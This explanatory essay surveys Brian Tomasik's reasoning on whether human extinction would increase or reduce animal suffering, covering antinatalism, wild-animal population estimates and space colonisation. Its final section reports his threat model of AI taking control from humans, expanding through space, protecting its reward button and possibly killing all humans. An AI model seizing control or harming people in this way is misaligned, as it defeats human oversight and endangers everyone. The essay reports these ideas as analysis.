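# Brian Tomasik on whether human extinction would hurt animals

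## Where does Tomasik discuss human extinction, and what does he assume?

Brian Tomasik is an American researcher and essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, especially in animals and in minds that may exist in the far future. Since 2006 he has collected his work on a website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, and in 2013 he co-founded the research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to the profile *Brian Tomasik* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he deserves more credit than perhaps any other individual for establishing wild animal welfare as a field.

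Tomasik's fullest treatment of whether animals would suffer more or less if humans died out is in *Strategic Considerations for Moral Antinatalists*, which a later discussion dates to 2016. The year is approximate because he keeps editing his pages after posting them, which is also why he prefers to cite his own articles by title. His site's index lists no essay titled "Would Human Extinction Hurt Animals?". People who favour extinction on moral grounds usually have in mind the harm that humans do to each other, to livestock and to ecosystems, but other animals also feel pain, as Moynihan (2020) observes in an article on such views, and they would go on suffering without us.

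### An essay for antinatalists

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or generally wrong, to create new people. Tomasik addresses what he calls "ethical antinatalists", who would hold this view even if the world were uncrowded and well run. The South African philosopher David Benatar is the best known ethical antinatalist. Within this group, Tomasik writes mainly for consequentialists, who judge an act by its outcomes, because someone who treats childlessness as a purely personal choice has little use for estimates of how an extra human affects the rest of the world.

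Tomasik argues against the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose founder, Les Knight, wants people to stop having children until the species is gone. Knight expects hunger and war to fade as the population falls, and the last humans to leave behind a planet "as close as possible to the Garden of Eden". Tomasik replies that extinction would end human suffering but not the starvation and violence among wild animals, which he thinks would probably increase.

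Tomasik's argument changes direction more than once, so parts of the essay can be quoted for either side. He begins with feasibility, arguing that even if 99% of people gave up having children, the other 1% would pass on their genes and their outlook. He then asks how each additional person affects other beings. A typical American eats at least 25 or so land animals a year and many more aquatic ones, and even a vegan's crops and car journeys kill several mammals, which suggests that fewer humans would be better for animals. But he also estimates that humans have reduced the number of wild animals, and this reverses the conclusion. He reverses it again because a civilisation that colonises space could create far more suffering than it ever prevented on Earth. He therefore concludes that the values people carry into the future matter more than how many people there are. He suggests that antinatalists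 might prevent more births in the long run by having children, who would probably share their concern, although for the most active campaigners the time and money that parenting takes probably outweigh this. He ends by advising antinatalists to be civil and to pick achievable goals, and he welcomes their movement despite his reservations.

### Why extreme suffering comes first

Tomasik holds a suffering-focused ethics, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. In *History of This Website*, he writes that before 2006 he was an ordinary utilitarian like Peter Singer and considered creating new happy beings a moral priority. He changed his mind that year after reading the philosopher David Pearce on the awfulness of suffering and meeting a friend who thought no happiness could outweigh the worst suffering.

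Tomasik's current view is close to negative utilitarianism, by which he means giving much more weight to suffering than most utilitarians do. He gives the example of a person who lives 80 extremely pleasant years but also endures five seconds of torture. The person's life as a whole went very well, but Tomasik thinks the five seconds deserve very high priority because the person was extremely badly off while they lasted.

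Tomasik explains this reasoning in his *Frequently asked questions*. He accepts empty individualism, the view that each moment of a life is in effect a separate individual. On this view, an animal's earlier pleasure cannot make up for the pain of being eaten alive, because the individual who felt the pleasure is not the one in pain. Creating a life therefore forces some individuals to suffer for the possible benefit of others. He adds that people who reject this view must still account for animals that are in severe pain for most of their lives.

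The other half of the ethical premise is that a being who never comes into existence suffers no harm by it. Lo Sapio (2024) sets out Benatar's version of the thought, which compares a world where some person X exists with one where X never does:

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present: bad | absent: good |
| Pleasure | present: good | absent: not bad |

Benatar argues that when someone never comes into existence, the absence of pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure deprives no one. He infers that coming into existence is always a harm. Tomasik makes the narrower claim that coming into existence harms an individual whose life may contain extreme suffering. Applied to animals, this means that an insect that never hatches is spared the risk of extreme suffering, and the happiness it would have had doesn't count as a loss.

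Critics find the implications hard to accept. *The Gift of Life*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a playground of happy children, one of whom scrapes her knee, cries, and soon goes back to playing. According to the essay, antinatalists have to prefer a barren planet to this. A scraped knee is not extreme suffering, so the example counts more against Benatar than against Tomasik. But if one child among millions died in agony, Tomasik would also have to prefer the barren planet. He more or less accepts this. In his reply to the philosopher Michael Plant, he writes that since some people are being brutally tortured right now, it would be unconscionable for a god to create our world, even if nothing better were possible.

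The antinatalism essay has an appendix on a related objection, that most people are glad to exist. Tomasik answers that birth is a kind of roulette. Some babies die painfully within days and some people have unbearable depression all their lives, and they suffer so that everyone else can have good lives. He thinks this is worse than Omelas, the fictional city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. He also doubts that the losers are few, and cites a figure of more than 15 million American adults, 6.7% of the total, with major depression in a given year. This is weak evidence, because he can only guess that a "non-trivial fraction" of those people wish they had never lived. His answer rests mainly on an intuition about forcing some to suffer for others, and he acknowledges that the judgment depends on one's moral intuitions. He could not point to a mistake in the view that a billion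 good lives can justify one terrible life.

The objection is weaker for animals anyway, because a fish that dies in its first week can't look back on a hard life and endorse it, as a person can.

### Why suffering may exceed happiness in nature

Tomasik's case about nature goes back to an early essay, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Tomasik, 2009), where he wrote that most animals probably endure more suffering than happiness, with a possible exception for those that live longer than about three years. He reasoned from his own preference to give up several years of life rather than suffer the pain of an average death in the wild. Knowing that others would not make that trade, he looked for an argument with weaker assumptions. The revised version of the essay, published in the journal *Relations* (Tomasik, 2015), develops that argument at length.

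Tomasik's argument starts with how many offspring animals have. A lioness may have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a mouse 1,000 young, a trout 20,000 and a cod a million or more. If a population stays roughly level, then on average one offspring survives to replace each parent and the rest die, most of them early. Biologists have traditionally used "r-selection" to mean having many offspring and investing little in each, and "K-selection" to mean the opposite. Small animals such as minnows and insects are mostly r-selected, and they vastly outnumber large ones (Tomasik cites an estimate of 10^18 insects). So the typical wild animal is a hatchling with a few days or weeks to live. Tomasik doubts that such a short life can contain enough pleasure to make up for death by starvation, disease or predation.

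Suppose a pair of beetles has 1,000 offspring, of which two survive to breed. Let D be the net badness of one early death, after subtracting whatever pleasure came before it, and H the net happiness of one full adult life. The two sides balance when

2 × H = 998 × D, or H = 499 × D.

Each surviving beetle's life would need to be 499 times as good as an early death is bad. For cod, the ratio would be in the hundreds of thousands.

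This assumes that all 998 can feel their deaths, but many may die as eggs or larvae that feel nothing. If one in ten is sentient, the required ratio drops to about 50, and if one in a hundred is, to about 5. Tomasik concludes that a "nontrivial fraction" of the young are probably conscious when they die. He relies on a 2005 review by the European Food Safety Authority, and on the finding that some embryos hatch early when they sense vibrations like those of a predator. But the same review says that most fish and amphibians hatch as poorly developed larvae. These animals have some of the largest broods, so the evidence for sentience is weakest where the most young die per parent. Tomasik then argues from expected value that, with so many animals, even a modest probability of sentience implies vast expected suffering, though less if the intensity of feeling depends on brain size.

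The size of D is just as uncertain. Tomasik notes that natural selection should limit everyday distress, since a traumatised animal functions badly, but that it does not limit the pain of a death the animal can no longer escape. He also addresses why animals with such bad lives do not kill themselves. Most of them probably do not understand death, they have no painless way to cause it, and hens in battery cages do not kill themselves either.

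The argument once had mathematical support too. The 2015 paper quotes the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who in 1995 derived an excess of suffering over enjoyment from an evolutionary model. Ng and Zach Groff later found an error in the model, and the corrected version does not settle which predominates. In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer*, Groff (2019) notes that many academic and lay writings rely on the 1995 result, often through several sources that all trace back to it. He adds that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates. *Don't Overupdate on Evolutionary Cost-Balancing Arguments* goes further and argues that mathematics and economic reasoning tell us little either way. Tomasik's count of early deaths never depended on Ng's model, so the error does not undermine it, but the argument has lost the only formal result that supported it.

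### The dispute with Michael Plant

Michael Plant criticized this reasoning in late 2016, in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*. He argues that nobody can know whether wild animals' lives are good or bad on balance, and that Tomasik gets his result by dwelling on the worst moments. His example is a zebra that lives 25 years and takes six minutes to die in a lion's jaws. If its life was otherwise pleasant, each minute of dying would have to be at least 2,190,000 times as bad as an average minute of living was good to cancel out the good in its life. Plant finds that hard to believe. He would also count the lion's enjoyment, though he grants that it is probably less intense than the zebra's pain.

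Tomasik answers that wild zebras live about nine years on average, which lowers the ratio to roughly 790,000, but he admits that this changes little. His main answer is that he finds it "viscerally obvious" that one such minute matters more than millions of minutes of mild happiness. He suspects that most people would disagree, and he concedes that many, maybe a majority, would say a zebra that reaches 25 has had a good life.

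Tomasik then denies that there is a fact about whether an animal's life contains more suffering than happiness. He compares the question to asking whether Alice is a better employee than Barbara, which depends on whether one chooses to count finished projects, revenue, or praise from colleagues. By his own values, he finds it very clear that suffering predominates in nature. He thinks it plausible that more than half of well-informed people would agree, but calls this "pretty unclear".

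Plant took this as a retreat. If there is no fact about how pleasure compares with pain, he asked, how can Tomasik say that there is more of one than the other? Plant compares the question to guessing which of two differently shaped containers holds more water, which has a factual answer even when nobody can measure it. In the comments below Plant's essay, Tomasik asked him how he would score a person who would not accept one second of torture for any amount of happiness. Perhaps that person would report minus infinity. One can set a floor on the scale, but the choice of floor is arbitrary and largely determines how much suffering counts against happiness. Plant's comparison does seem to presuppose a unit that nobody has defined. Still, Plant is right that the 2015 paper reads as a claim about the world, and Tomasik's defence turns it into a claim about the world as seen by people with certain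 values. The two claims are easily confused. Under a copy of Groff's post, a reader asked Tomasik whether his statement that pleasure cannot outweigh unbearable suffering was ethics or an empirical claim about animals, and he pointed to his reply to Plant.

Plant's most damaging charge is probably that Tomasik's argument is a "bait and switch", which wins the reader's sympathy with a zebra but relies on flies for its numbers. Plant argues that an animal with few offspring needs a rich system of reward and punishment to keep them alive, while an "r-selected" animal, which may have thousands, can run "on autopilot", so the animals with the worst lives may be the ones that feel least. Tomasik agrees about the general trend, but replies that land invertebrates outweigh all vertebrates combined by one estimate, and probably exceed them by even more in neuron count, so the small animals still matter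 more in total, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Fish and some small birds and mammals are also r-selected, and few people doubt that they can suffer.

Tomasik makes another concession that weakens his argument more. If evolution matches the pain of an injury to the reproductive prospects it destroys, then an injury should hurt a short-lived animal less, relative to the value of a year of its life. In the beetle example, a hatchling has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a breeding adult. If its death is accordingly 1/500 as bad as an adult life is good, the 998 deaths add up to 1.996 × H, against 2 × H for the survivors, and the enormous imbalance disappears. Tomasik doubts that feeling tracks fitness so precisely, and nobody has shown that it does. But the calculation shows how much his conclusion depends on D, which no one knows how to measure.

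How much this matters depends on the reader's ethics. Someone who shares Tomasik's can leave D uncertain, because on that view a population in which some animals die in agony is worse than no population, however much the others enjoy their lives. For a classical utilitarian, who gives equal weight to equal amounts of pleasure and pain, the answer depends on D. If the average short life is slightly good, then more wild animals would be an improvement, and a human extinction that made room for them would help animals in that respect.

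## Would wild animals suffer more on an Earth without humans?

The fate of farmed animals after human extinction is easier to predict than the number of wild animals, which depends mostly on ecology. About 24 billion land animals live on farms at any one time, almost 18 billion of them chickens, according to the UN statistics that Tomasik (2009) reproduces in *How Many Wild Animals Are There?*. If people vanished, the animals in closed sheds would die of thirst or hunger within days, and nobody would breed more. Predators would probably kill off the other domestic animals, although dogs and horses might return to something like their wild ancestors, according to *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a March 2025 post on the EA Forum. Fishing and animal experiments would stop too. The livestock figures understate how many animals would be affected,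 because most farmed animals are invertebrates, as the research group Rethink Priorities notes in *The scale of direct human impact on invertebrates*.

For anyone who thinks factory farms contain the worst suffering on Earth, the end of factory farming may nearly settle the question. The case is strongest on views that refuse to add up pain across individuals, because then no number of insects can outweigh one tormented hen. According to the forum post, extinction looks good for animals by default on such a view, but people may underestimate how intense suffering in the wild can be. Tomasik, however, does add up suffering across individuals, and wild animals vastly outnumber farmed ones.

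### How farming limits the number of wild animals

Animals live on plants, or on other animals that do. An area's net primary production, which is the plant matter that grows there in a year minus what the plants use themselves, therefore limits how many animals it can feed. People reduce the amount that reaches wild animals by replacing forests and grasslands with fields, roads and buildings, where less may grow, and by carrying off much of what does grow as food, animal feed, fuel and timber.

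Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025) estimated both effects in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*. Without any land use, plant growth on land in 2020 would have contained 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon. People harvested 10.3 billion tonnes, and changes to the land reduced growth by 1.4 billion, which left 81% of the potential for wild animals and other organisms. Irrigation and fertiliser often make fields grow more than wild vegetation would, but people harvest so much that less than a third of the fields' potential growth remains for other life.

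These figures give a rough idea of how much more food wild animals would have if people disappeared, though Matej and colleagues make no such forecast. If all land returned to its potential, the supply would rise 23%, from 50.6 billion tonnes to 62.3 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because part of the harvest already feeds small animals. Crop roots stay in the soil, flies and rats eat food waste, and a 2007 study that Tomasik cites on Reducing Suffering implies that about 30% of what people harvest returns directly to the land it came from. If the entire harvest already fed wild animals, the gain would be only about 2%.

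Food limits the number of soil animals, but ploughing and pesticides also harm them directly. Burton, Contu and colleagues (2022), in *Land use and soil characteristics affect soil organisms differently from above-ground assemblages*, compared thousands of sites worldwide and found markedly fewer soil organisms in cropland and tree plantations than in primary vegetation or pasture. But grazing land covers three times as much of the Earth as cropland, so the return of wild habitat might add few soil animals on most of the land people now farm. Soil life also recovered slowly where vegetation had grown back.

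Farming thus creates some animals and prevents others from existing. Michael St Jules discusses many of the same questions as Tomasik in a series of forum posts called *Human impacts on animals*, but without focusing specifically on suffering. In a comment under one of the posts, *Which animals are most affected by fishing?* (2024), he concludes that reducing animal farming frees land, which can lead to more wild insects and therefore more suffering.

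### Eleven billion insects per birth

Tomasik's *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering* (2016) begins with studies that report steep declines in animal numbers. One found that invertebrate populations had fallen by 45% in 40 years. At a nature reserve in northwest Germany, the mass of insects caught in traps fell by 78% between 1989 and 2013.

Tomasik distrusts these figures, partly because such indices average the declines of different species. If elephants decline by 80% and mice not at all, the average decline is 40%, but with 1,000 mice for every elephant, the total number of animals has barely changed. The German traps also caught mainly flying insects, so they provide little evidence about soil animals such as mites and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects). His main reason for doubt is that plant growth has not fallen nearly as much.

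To be cautious, he assumes that people have reduced the number of insects by only 10%. With about 10^18 insects alive and 7 billion people, this gives

10^18 × 0.1 ÷ (7 × 10^9) = 1.4 × 10^7

insect-years prevented per person per year, where an insect-year is one insect alive for one year. In the antinatalism essay on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he adds that about ten insects die painfully in each insect-year and that a typical American lives for 79 years:

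1.4 × 10^7 × 10 × 79 = 1.1 × 10^10.

By this estimate, one birth in the United States prevents about 11 billion insect lives. Because 1.4 × 10^7 is a world average, Tomasik thinks the figure for rich countries is probably higher.

Tomasik's estimate of 1.4 × 10^7 insect-years prevented per person each year can be multiplied by today's 8 billion people, though he does not do this himself. The total is 1.1 × 10^17 a year, about 11% of an insect population of 10^18. This agrees with his statement that humans have reduced wild-animal populations by "~10% or more", but it is little evidence for it, because he derived the per-person figure from an assumed 10% reduction.

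His cross-checks give better support, and make a figure near 10% at least believable. Forests covered about 46% of the land before industrialisation and cover 31% now. If a hectare of forest holds one and a half times as many insects as a hectare of other land, that loss alone has reduced insect numbers by 6%. He also cites an estimate that changes in land cover have reduced plant growth by about 5%, and another that people had reduced the number of breeding birds by a fifth to a quarter by 1990.

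Another calculation that is not Tomasik's compares the roughly 25 land animals an American eats each year with the roughly 1.4 × 10^8 insect lives the average person prevents in the same time. The insects outweigh the farmed animals if one insect's life counts for more than about one five-millionth of a farmed animal's.

Tomasik estimates that a chicken has about 2,500 times as many neurons as an insect, which he rounds up to 10,000 because some insects are very small. If moral weight, meaning how much one animal's suffering counts compared with another's, is proportional to the number of neurons, an insect counts for 1/10,000 of a chicken, more than 500 times the threshold. Even if there is only a 1% chance that insects feel anything, their expected weight is still about five times the threshold. But the comparison omits aquatic animals and assumes that suffering is equally intense on farms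 and in the wild. If life in a chicken shed is five times as bad as life in the wild, then at that 1% chance, farmed and wild suffering are roughly equal.

### From one person to the whole species

The average effect per person may differ from the effect of one extra person, or of everyone disappearing. Tomasik shows this in his analysis on Reducing Suffering of a 2013 study by the ecologist Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues. In 1910, plants on land grew about 49 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with a potential 52 billion without human land use. By 2005 growth had risen to 55 billion, mainly, according to the study's model, because plants grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide. Tomasik estimates that without this boost growth would have fallen to about 48 billion. So the first one or two billion people reduced plant growth by about 3 billion tonnes a year, and the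 next five or six billion would have reduced it by only about 1 billion more. An extra birth today may therefore prevent far fewer insects than the per-person average.

The same numbers make it unclear whether humanity has reduced wild-animal suffering. Actual growth in 2005 was higher than the 52 billion tonnes that Tomasik assumes for a world without people. He concludes that humanity may have slightly lowered or slightly raised the food supply of small animals, depending on how much of the harvest ends up feeding them. This conclusion is much weaker than what he wrote for antinatalists.

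Human extinction might increase the number of wild animals even if humanity has not reduced it so far, because the harvest would stop at once while the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air long after people had gone. Potential plant growth in 2005 was 59 billion tonnes, so an Earth that people had just left could feed more wild animals than one they had never inhabited. The boost would fade over thousands of years, and Krausmann and colleagues advise caution about its size.

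More food also would not necessarily mean more small animals. A world without people would plausibly contain many more large animals, which the forum post gives as a reason to doubt that total numbers would rise. A large grazer eats plants that could otherwise feed many insects. Tomasik describes the reverse process, in which small species multiply after people wipe out their larger competitors for food. Nobody seems to have worked out how big this effect would be. The post criticizes discussions of the subject for rarely going beyond the remark that wild animals will go on suffering, and its author came to see the effect of extinction as much less clear than before.

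Much also depends on what kills the humans. In *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* (2025), the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argues that whatever wiped out humanity would probably be an ecological catastrophe as well. A nuclear war or an asteroid that darkened the sky would kill plants and animals across the planet. A virus that infected only humans would let habitats regrow, and Tomasik's argument fits this case best.

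Bentham's Bulldog reports that after the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, plankton communities were unstable for 1.8 million years and the number of species took about 10 million years to recover. He argues that the current loss of species could likewise reduce the number of arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans, for millions of years. If so, their numbers would stay low even without people. But the survivors of mass extinctions tend to be small and quick to breed, a warmer climate may suit insects, and diversity almost doubled after the extinction at the end of the Triassic. He is only about 65% confident that humans will reduce animal suffering in the long run. He is more confident that wild animals benefit from civilisation for as long as it survives and stays on Earth, which is close to Tomasik's view.

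To show how much the long run could matter, Bentham's Bulldog supposes that people now alive reduce the number of insects by 1% for the next million years. That would prevent 10^22 insect-years, 100,000 times Tomasik's figure of 10^17 for a single year. But the 1% is a guess, and fossils are a poor guide to it because they mostly record how many kinds of animals existed, not how many individuals. A reader of the forum copy of the post objected that one species can easily outnumber five others combined. Bentham's Bulldog replied that diversity is the best proxy available for the distant past. He also quotes research that found evidence of lower plant growth after mass extinctions, which is more relevant to how many animals lived.

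His other argument is that productive places such as rainforests have more arthropods than deserts do. This is true, but the relation between productivity and arthropod numbers is loose. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, found the greatest mass of soil arthropods in tropical and subtropical forests, but the greatest number in cold northern forests, at about 200,000 per square metre. Plant growth may therefore predict the total mass of animals fairly well but their number poorly.

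Finally, whether extinction would be worse for wild animals depends on what people would otherwise have done. Tomasik expects that technology could eventually shrink each person's effect on the environment, because most people want to preserve nature. If people let farmland return to forest, there might be as many wild animals as there would be after extinction. But he also quotes a writer who imagines a future civilisation sending out tiny drones to give palliative care to nearly every dying animal on Earth.

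### Which animals count

If only mammals and birds can suffer, the two effects of extinction roughly cancel out. Tomasik supposes that there are 500 billion wild mammals and birds and that people have reduced their number by 10%, so there are about 50 billion fewer than there would otherwise be. If each of the 24 billion farmed animals suffers twice as much as a wild one, they count as 48 billion wild animals. Either number could easily be wrong by more than the difference between them, and he warns that his figure for wild animals may be off by a factor of ten. Counting animals by weight makes extinction look better, because farmed mammals now outweigh wild land mammals. Caltech's *Human dominance soars while wild biomass and movement decline* reports that the mass of wild mammals has fallen by about 70% since 1850, while that of domesticated animals has risen by about 400%.

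Counting fish changes this balance. Tomasik estimates that there are between 10^13 and 10^15 fish, so a change of just 1% would involve at least 100 billion, four times the number of livestock alive. St Jules's best guess is that the total number of fish would fall if fishing stopped, because fishing has removed so many large predators that the small fish they eat have become more common. In *The moral ambiguity of fishing* (2024), he cites an analysis in which plant-eating sea animals were 2.83 times less abundant inside marine reserves than outside them. For someone who thinks that most fish have bad lives, a fall in numbers would be another point in favour of human extinction.

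But the effects continue down the food chain. The Peruvian anchoveta, which people catch in larger numbers than any other fish, eats krill and copepods, both small crustaceans. Catching anchoveta leaves fewer fish to eat copepods but more krill, which also eat them, so the number of copepods could rise or fall. St Jules guesses that it rises in this case, but he says he is "clueless" about whether fishing as a whole makes life in the sea better or worse.

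If insects count, the result depends on how much weight they get. Tomasik converts the world's farmed animals into an equivalent number of wild insects and compares it with the 10^17 insects that he thinks people prevent from existing. When he weights animals by their number of neurons, he also assumes that a year on a farm is five times as bad as a year in the wild.

| Weighting | Farmed animals | Equivalent in wild insects |
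|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 billion poultry | 1 × 10^15 |
| Neurons | 4.5 billion cattle, sheep, pigs and similar animals | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| Body mass | 1.4 billion cattle | 7 × 10^16 |

If animals are weighted by their number of neurons, the insects outweigh the cattle about thirty to one, and human extinction looks bad for animals. Cattle alone nearly match the insects if the weighting is by body mass instead, and adding pigs, sheep and chickens could reverse the result. Tomasik thinks insects deserve more weight than their body mass gives them, but he presents this as his own moral judgment, which ecological evidence can't confirm.

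Counting still smaller animals makes the totals larger and the answer less certain. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the soil contains about 10^19 arthropods, more than 95% of them mites and springtails. If people had reduced this total by 10%, Tomasik's figure per person would be about ten times too low. But nobody knows whether people have done so. Springtails are abundant in some landscapes that people have altered, according to *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*.

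Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, are even more numerous than insects. In *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther estimate that surface soils contain 4.4 × 10^20 of them. Even if each nematode had a thousandth of an insect's moral weight, together they would count for almost half as much as Tomasik's 10^18 insects. About 38% of nematodes live in sub-Arctic regions, where people farm very little, so the end of farming would hardly affect those. The warming that people left behind might affect them more, but van den Hoogen and colleagues have only preliminary results on how nematodes will respond to climate change.

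## Would humans, AI or another species spread more suffering into space?

If Tomasik is right that people reduce wild-animal suffering, they do it by taking habitat from Earth's many animals. Life is rare elsewhere in the galaxy, so there is almost no wild-animal suffering to reduce there. A civilisation that settled other planets and stars could only add animals and other minds, some of which would suffer. In the antinatalism essay on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik therefore concludes that humanity's net effect "on a cosmic timescale is likely to be very negative".

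Tomasik had worried about this for years. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, he wrote that the suffering in nature today is small compared with what our descendants could cause or prevent. He wanted activists to focus first on ensuring that future people use their power to prevent wild-animal suffering rather than multiply it.

### Animals on other planets and in computers

Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, describes three ways colonisers might create more animals. The most familiar is terraforming, or changing a planet's atmosphere and chemistry until life from Earth can survive there. Microbes would go first, then plants, and eventually perhaps animals. Tomasik cites a 2011 review by M. J. Fogg, who considered animals on Mars a distant possibility. Even the early stages would help settlers, because a thicker atmosphere would shield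 them from cosmic rays and reduce their need for pressure suits. People could therefore start terraforming Mars for practical reasons, long before anyone had to decide whether to release animals there.

A civilisation could also send microbes to other planets and let them evolve there, a practice called directed panspermia. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that aliens might have started life on Earth this way. A rocket moving at a thousandth of the speed of light would cross 100,000 light-years in 100 million years, and frozen bacteria might survive the trip. The scientist Michael Mautner wants humans to seed other planets with life. He thinks we should maximise the total amount of life, measured in kilogram-years of living matter, and argues that the way organisms strive to survive and reproduce shows life's purpose. Tomasik replies that this confuses what living things collectively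 bring about with what people have reason to want.

Panspermia would probably produce animals slowly, if at all. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, but multicellular life appeared only 800 million years ago, by one estimate that Tomasik cites. Crick and Orgel thought that many of the suitable planets would have atmospheres hostile to higher forms of life. Tomasik expects most spacefaring life to be digital rather than microbial, because a civilisation advanced enough to send microbes could also send spacecraft that build copies of themselves.

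His third route is simulations that contain sentient beings. These would be digital minds, which run on computers and may be able to suffer. Tomasik imagines descendants of today's nature lovers exploring virtual forests, where the animals have digital brains detailed enough to feel being eaten. Other animals might be only background, such as a fly caught in a spider's web in a virtual living room. Game designers could create monsters as sentient as today's wild animals, and biologists might run evolution over and over to study it. Some environmentalists might even want simulated wilderness that nobody ever visits, because they value nature for its own sake.

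Nobody knows whether a computer program can suffer. If none can, only biological animals could suffer, and colonising space would probably cause much less suffering than Tomasik fears.

### One planet against a billion

Tomasik expects multicellular life on Earth to last at most another 800 million years or so. He compares the suffering of wild animals over that time with the suffering of sentient minds on billions of planets for trillions of years. The following illustration, which is not his, takes the low end of his figures for space and counts in planet-years, one planet-year being one inhabited planet for one year:

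Earth: 1 × 8 × 10^8 = 8 × 10^8 planet-years

Space: 10^9 × 10^12 = 10^21 planet-years

Suppose that humans stayed on Earth and kept wild-animal suffering 10% lower the whole time, using Tomasik's estimate of their effect so far. They would prevent the equivalent of 8 × 10^7 planet-years. If p is the probability that they colonise space instead, the harm they risk equals this benefit when

p × 10^21 = 8 × 10^7, or p = 8 × 10^-14.

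That is close to 10^-13, or one in ten trillion. Any higher chance of colonisation makes humanity's expected effect on suffering bad.

This assumes that each colonised planet contains as much suffering as Earth, but the conclusion would hold even if that assumption were far off. If the average colonised planet had only a millionth of Earth's suffering, the threshold would rise to about 10^-7, or one in ten million, which is still very low given that humans have already landed robots on Mars.

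The calculation also assumes that nobody else would colonise the same planets if humans died out, and this matters much more. Let h be the chance that surviving humans colonise space and H the suffering they would cause by doing so. Let r be the chance that someone else colonises space after human extinction, and R the suffering they would cause. Then extinction reduces the expected suffering in space only if

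h × H > r × R.

If humans would spread as much suffering into space as whatever replaced them, human extinction would not change the total. But the totals are so large that a difference of one part in ten trillion would outweigh everything people do for or against wild animals on Earth. On this view, the effect of extinction on suffering depends almost entirely on who replaces us, and the insect counts hardly matter.

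The same arithmetic shows why Tomasik cares more about the values of future people than about their number. A larger population might colonise space sooner, but delaying the colonisation of a billion planets by a century would avoid only 10^11 planet-years of suffering. Colonisers who caused 1% less suffering would avoid 10^19 planet-years, a hundred million times as much.

### Four futures

| Future | Wild animals on Earth | Colonisation of space |
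|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in control | Perhaps 10% fewer than without people | Likely if civilisation lasts |
| AI successors take over | Possibly none | Very likely |
| Earth stays wild | As many as land and sea can feed, for up to 800 million years | None |
| Earth is wild until another species develops technology | The same, until that species changes the planet | Tomasik guesses a 10% chance after human extinction |

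On Tomasik's assumptions, an Earth that stays wild has the least total suffering of the four outcomes, but it may be the worst for animals on Earth.

His guess about another species comes from *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013; last updated December 2017). Evolution took roughly 400 million years to get from the first insects to humans. Tomasik allows Earth another billion years of life in this essay, which would be enough time for a similar evolution even if cockroaches were the most complex survivors of a disaster.

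If a pathogen killed only people, other mammals would have a head start. About 35 million years ago, whales and dolphins became much more intelligent, at least as measured by the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Their quotient rose from 0.5 to 2.1, and some species later reached 4 or 5, compared with about 7 for humans.

A large brain is not enough to produce a civilisation, though. Tomasik finds it hard to imagine a species keeping written records underwater, and dinosaurs lasted at least 135 million years without building a civilisation. He also suspects that humans have already passed most of the "Great Filter", whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to develop into a spacefaring civilisation. A new species would have to get through parts of it again.

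On balance, Tomasik expects such a species to be less compassionate than humans, because humans value compassion highly and a random other species would probably value something else. He thinks bonobos might treat other minds better than we do, but that chimpanzees or killer whales could be much worse. Simon Knutsson, who also works on reducing suffering, pointed out to him that a species has to cooperate to travel to other stars, which may select for more peaceful ones. Tomasik answers that authoritarian rule or strong loyalty within a group could stop infighting without making the species care about outsiders.

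There is very little evidence for either position, since humans are the only technological species anyone has observed. Human compassion also has limits. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik notes that many brilliant people eat meat while fully aware of how much suffering it causes.

Still, a replacement species would have to be much worse than us for human extinction to increase expected suffering. If surviving humans had a 50% chance of colonising space, and another species had a 10% chance after our extinction, that species would have to cause more than five times as much suffering by colonising space as we would. Tomasik reasons similarly, and concludes that the possibility of a replacement is unlikely to dominate the calculation as long as the new civilisation is no more than several times worse than ours.

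A disaster that leaves survivors is more likely than one that causes extinction. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik cites, the median respondent put the chance of nuclear wars killing more than a billion people at 10%, and the chance of their causing extinction at 1%. Survivors would probably rebuild, and the economist Robin Hanson has estimated that they could return to our population and productivity within twenty thousand years. Tomasik worries that the new society might be harsher. If hostile countries then raced to build powerful AI, he thinks the future could be worse than a cautious and cooperative one by "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%".

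For this reason he first thought that even someone who cares only about suffering might want to prevent catastrophes. In a July 2015 note he said he had become less hopeful about this, because some catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, have a real chance of killing everyone rather than just causing chaos. He no longer supported work to reduce extinction risks other than AI. He considered AI a "very different matter", since most AIs capable of causing our extinction would colonise space themselves.

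### Why AI might not leave a wild Earth

Unlike an engineered virus that killed everyone, an AI that took control from humans would still have goals to pursue. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, last updated January 2019), Tomasik argues that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to colonise space, if only to build supercomputers and learn more. An AI that only wanted to press its own reward button might still expand, to protect itself from aliens or to find out whether it could change physics and fit in more presses before the stars burn out. Even an AI built to kill people might want enormous computers to verify that it had succeeded.

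Tomasik allows for some exceptions. An AI that looks for a good enough plan, starting with the simple ones, might kill all humans without leaving Earth. Less capable machines, such as armed drones that attack people on sight, wouldn't colonize space, but he doubts they could cause extinction, because people in submarines and shelters would survive and people elsewhere could fight back.

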